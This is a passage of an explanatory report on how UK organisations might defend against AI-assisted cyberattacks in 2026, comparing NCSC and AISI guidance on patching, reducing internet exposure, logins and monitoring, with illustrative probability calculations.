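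Organisations also have more fixes to install. In May 2026, the NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* warned of a wave of fixes for "decades of technical debt", meaning old problems that developers had put off. The wave had arrived by November. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports Horne as saying that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had received fixes for more than a thousand in a month.

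The workload doesn't grow in proportion to the number of fixes, because one update can contain hundreds of them. Each fix also permanently removes a flaw from every machine that receives it. But updates sometimes break other software, so a hospital may want to test one before installing it on the computers that run its scanners. An organisation that must patch within hours has little time to test. It can update systems that anyone on the internet can reach immediately and test updates before installing them on other systems, which leaves some risk inside the network until those systems are updated.

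Martin reported on 3 November that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of vulnerabilities being found. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Both can be true if attackers were mainly using AI to exploit old weaknesses faster, rather than newly discovered ones. In that case, many victims could have protected themselves with long-available fixes and settings, and patching new flaws quickly mattered less than it might seem.

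### Do defenders have to cover everything?

Defenders have to protect every system because an attacker needs only one way in. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) warns that AI could add to this disadvantage if defenders can't afford to use the best models across everything they own, while attackers can afford to use them on a small part of it.

This is a serious problem at the edge of a network, where one flaw may be enough. Suppose a company has 100 systems on the internet, each with an independent 2% chance of an exploitable flaw. The chance that at least one is open to attack is

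1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

Halving the flaw rate to 1% reduces this to 63%. Keeping the 2% rate but taking 90 of the systems off the internet reduces it to 18%. A company that can't maintain everything perfectly may therefore benefit more from having less to maintain than from maintaining it somewhat better.

The defender has a better chance once the intruder is inside, because every step of the intruder's route has to work. Suppose a network has 100 separate routes to its main database, each depending on four weaknesses, and the company fixes half of all the weaknesses at random. A given route stays open with probability 0.5⁴, or about 6%, so at least one of the 100 almost certainly stays open. If the company fixes 80% of the weaknesses, a given route stays open with probability 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, and there is about an 85% chance that all 100 are closed.

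Real routes overlap, so the numbers are only illustrative. For example, changing one administrator password used on every machine could close dozens of routes. But the calculation shows why partial improvement can be worthwhile even though the network is never perfect.

A route into a company's systems is dangerous only if someone finds it, and human attackers don't have time to look everywhere. Companies may have relied on this protection without realising it, and AI weakens it. According to Martin, the NCSC warned in November that a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years could now be found in minutes. A company that was safe mainly because nobody had looked closely now needs to fix more of its weaknesses to be as safe as before.

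### Who acts on the logs?

Most organisations that suffer a breach respond far too slowly to stop an AI attack. ReversingLabs cites IBM's 2026 breach report, which put the average time to identify and contain a breach at 247 days, six days longer than in 2025. By comparison, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took about 15 hours.

The 247-day average makes defenders look worse than they are. It includes the time to contain a breach as well as the time to notice it, and an intrusion that staff stop in the first hour may never count as a breach. A few very long cases can also raise the average. Even so, a company that reads its logs once a month would learn about a 15-hour attack only after it was over.

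Logs are more useful if software monitors them constantly and raises an alarm. The autumn attacks were noisy, which made them easy to detect, but the NCSC warned that this might change if future frameworks are designed to be stealthier. Someone also has to be available to respond to alarms at any hour. Large companies can employ staff around the clock and smaller ones can pay an outside service, but either is a continuing expense, unlike installing free updates.

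Automatic responses could help, such as disconnecting a laptop that suddenly starts copying a database. But a false alarm would disconnect an employee doing legitimate work, and an attacker might trigger alarms on purpose to shut a business down. Chismon said that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, partly because autonomous defences were not yet mature enough to rely on. The AI defender that locked itself out in the experiment by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues is a small example.

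Logging belongs on AISI's list, but it is the measure most likely to give organisations a false sense of security. An organisation can follow the April advice fully, keep excellent records and still have nobody who would notice an intrusion in time.

### What the NCSC asked for in December

On 1 December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy. The same day, the NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, a post by Peter Haigh.

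The compromise of Zero Energy is a warning against relying on hardening alone, but it does not refute AISI's April advice. The range's systems were so far behind on updates that they would probably have failed Cyber Essentials' 14-day rule. The range also had no security team, so it couldn't test whether logs would have helped.

According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC also cautioned that the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of UK company networks, particularly those that didn't meet Cyber Essentials or the Cyber Assessment Framework. It expected such attacks to be detectable, but detection helps only if someone responds in time.

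The NCSC still recommended the basics, but it set much stricter terms for them than AISI or the ministers had in April:

| Area | April: AISI and Kendall and Jarvis | December: NCSC, as reported by KBY Technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | Install regularly | Install within hours on internet-facing systems |
| Internet exposure | No specific advice | Disconnect anything that doesn't need the internet |
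| Old systems | Outdated software listed as a common weakness | Replace or remove internet-facing systems that staff can't scan, patch or monitor |
| Logins | Robust access controls | Passkeys where possible, otherwise multi-factor authentication |
| Monitoring | Comprehensive logging | Continuous monitoring for signs of compromise |
| Risk assessment | Regular discussion by the board | Treat analyses from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date |

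A passkey is a login stored on a device such as a phone, so an intruder has no password to steal and reuse.

The biggest change is to how quickly companies should install updates. A company that takes ten days to install a critical fix satisfies Cyber Essentials but is far too slow for the December advice. The certificate is still a useful minimum, but a board would be wrong to treat it as proof of readiness for AI-driven attacks.

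The advice to reduce exposure is the most useful addition because it also makes the deadline more realistic. A team may be able to patch ten internet-facing systems within hours, but not a hundred. The NCSC suggests moving many systems behind identity management or a virtual private network (VPN), so that staff must log in before they can reach them. The VPN then becomes the entrance to everything behind it, so it needs the fastest updates and the closest monitoring.

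The NCSC also recommends that organisations assume any internet-facing system they cannot maintain may already be compromised, until they can replace it. The April advice was mostly about keeping intruders out. This assumption, like the December recommendations to test backups and make sure systems can be isolated, shifts some of the effort to finding intruders who are already inside and limiting the damage they can do. Kendall and Jarvis had asked companies to rehearse for an incident but had put less emphasis on containing one.

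KBY Technologies points out, and the NCSC acknowledges, that none of the measures are new, so it is unclear why organisations would follow them now. Cyber Essentials had existed for ten years by 2024, yet the NCSC's 2025 review recorded a 50% rise in "highly significant" incidents over the previous year. Jarnecki (2025), in *Joseph Jarnecki responds to the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review*, questioned whether the UK's strategy was working fast enough. The rise in incidents suggests that advice alone has not been enough, though it doesn't show that the measures fail, because many victims may not have adopted them.

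Money is part of the reason. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving UK organisations exposed and called for urgent investment. A small firm can switch on automatic updates immediately, but a water company with a 20-year-old control system may have no update to install and no way to switch the system off while it builds a replacement.

Such organisations may have little time to act. The NCSC expects AI-enabled attackers to be exploiting known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure by 2028, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. If replacing a control system takes three years, its owner will have to rely on isolation and monitoring in the meantime.
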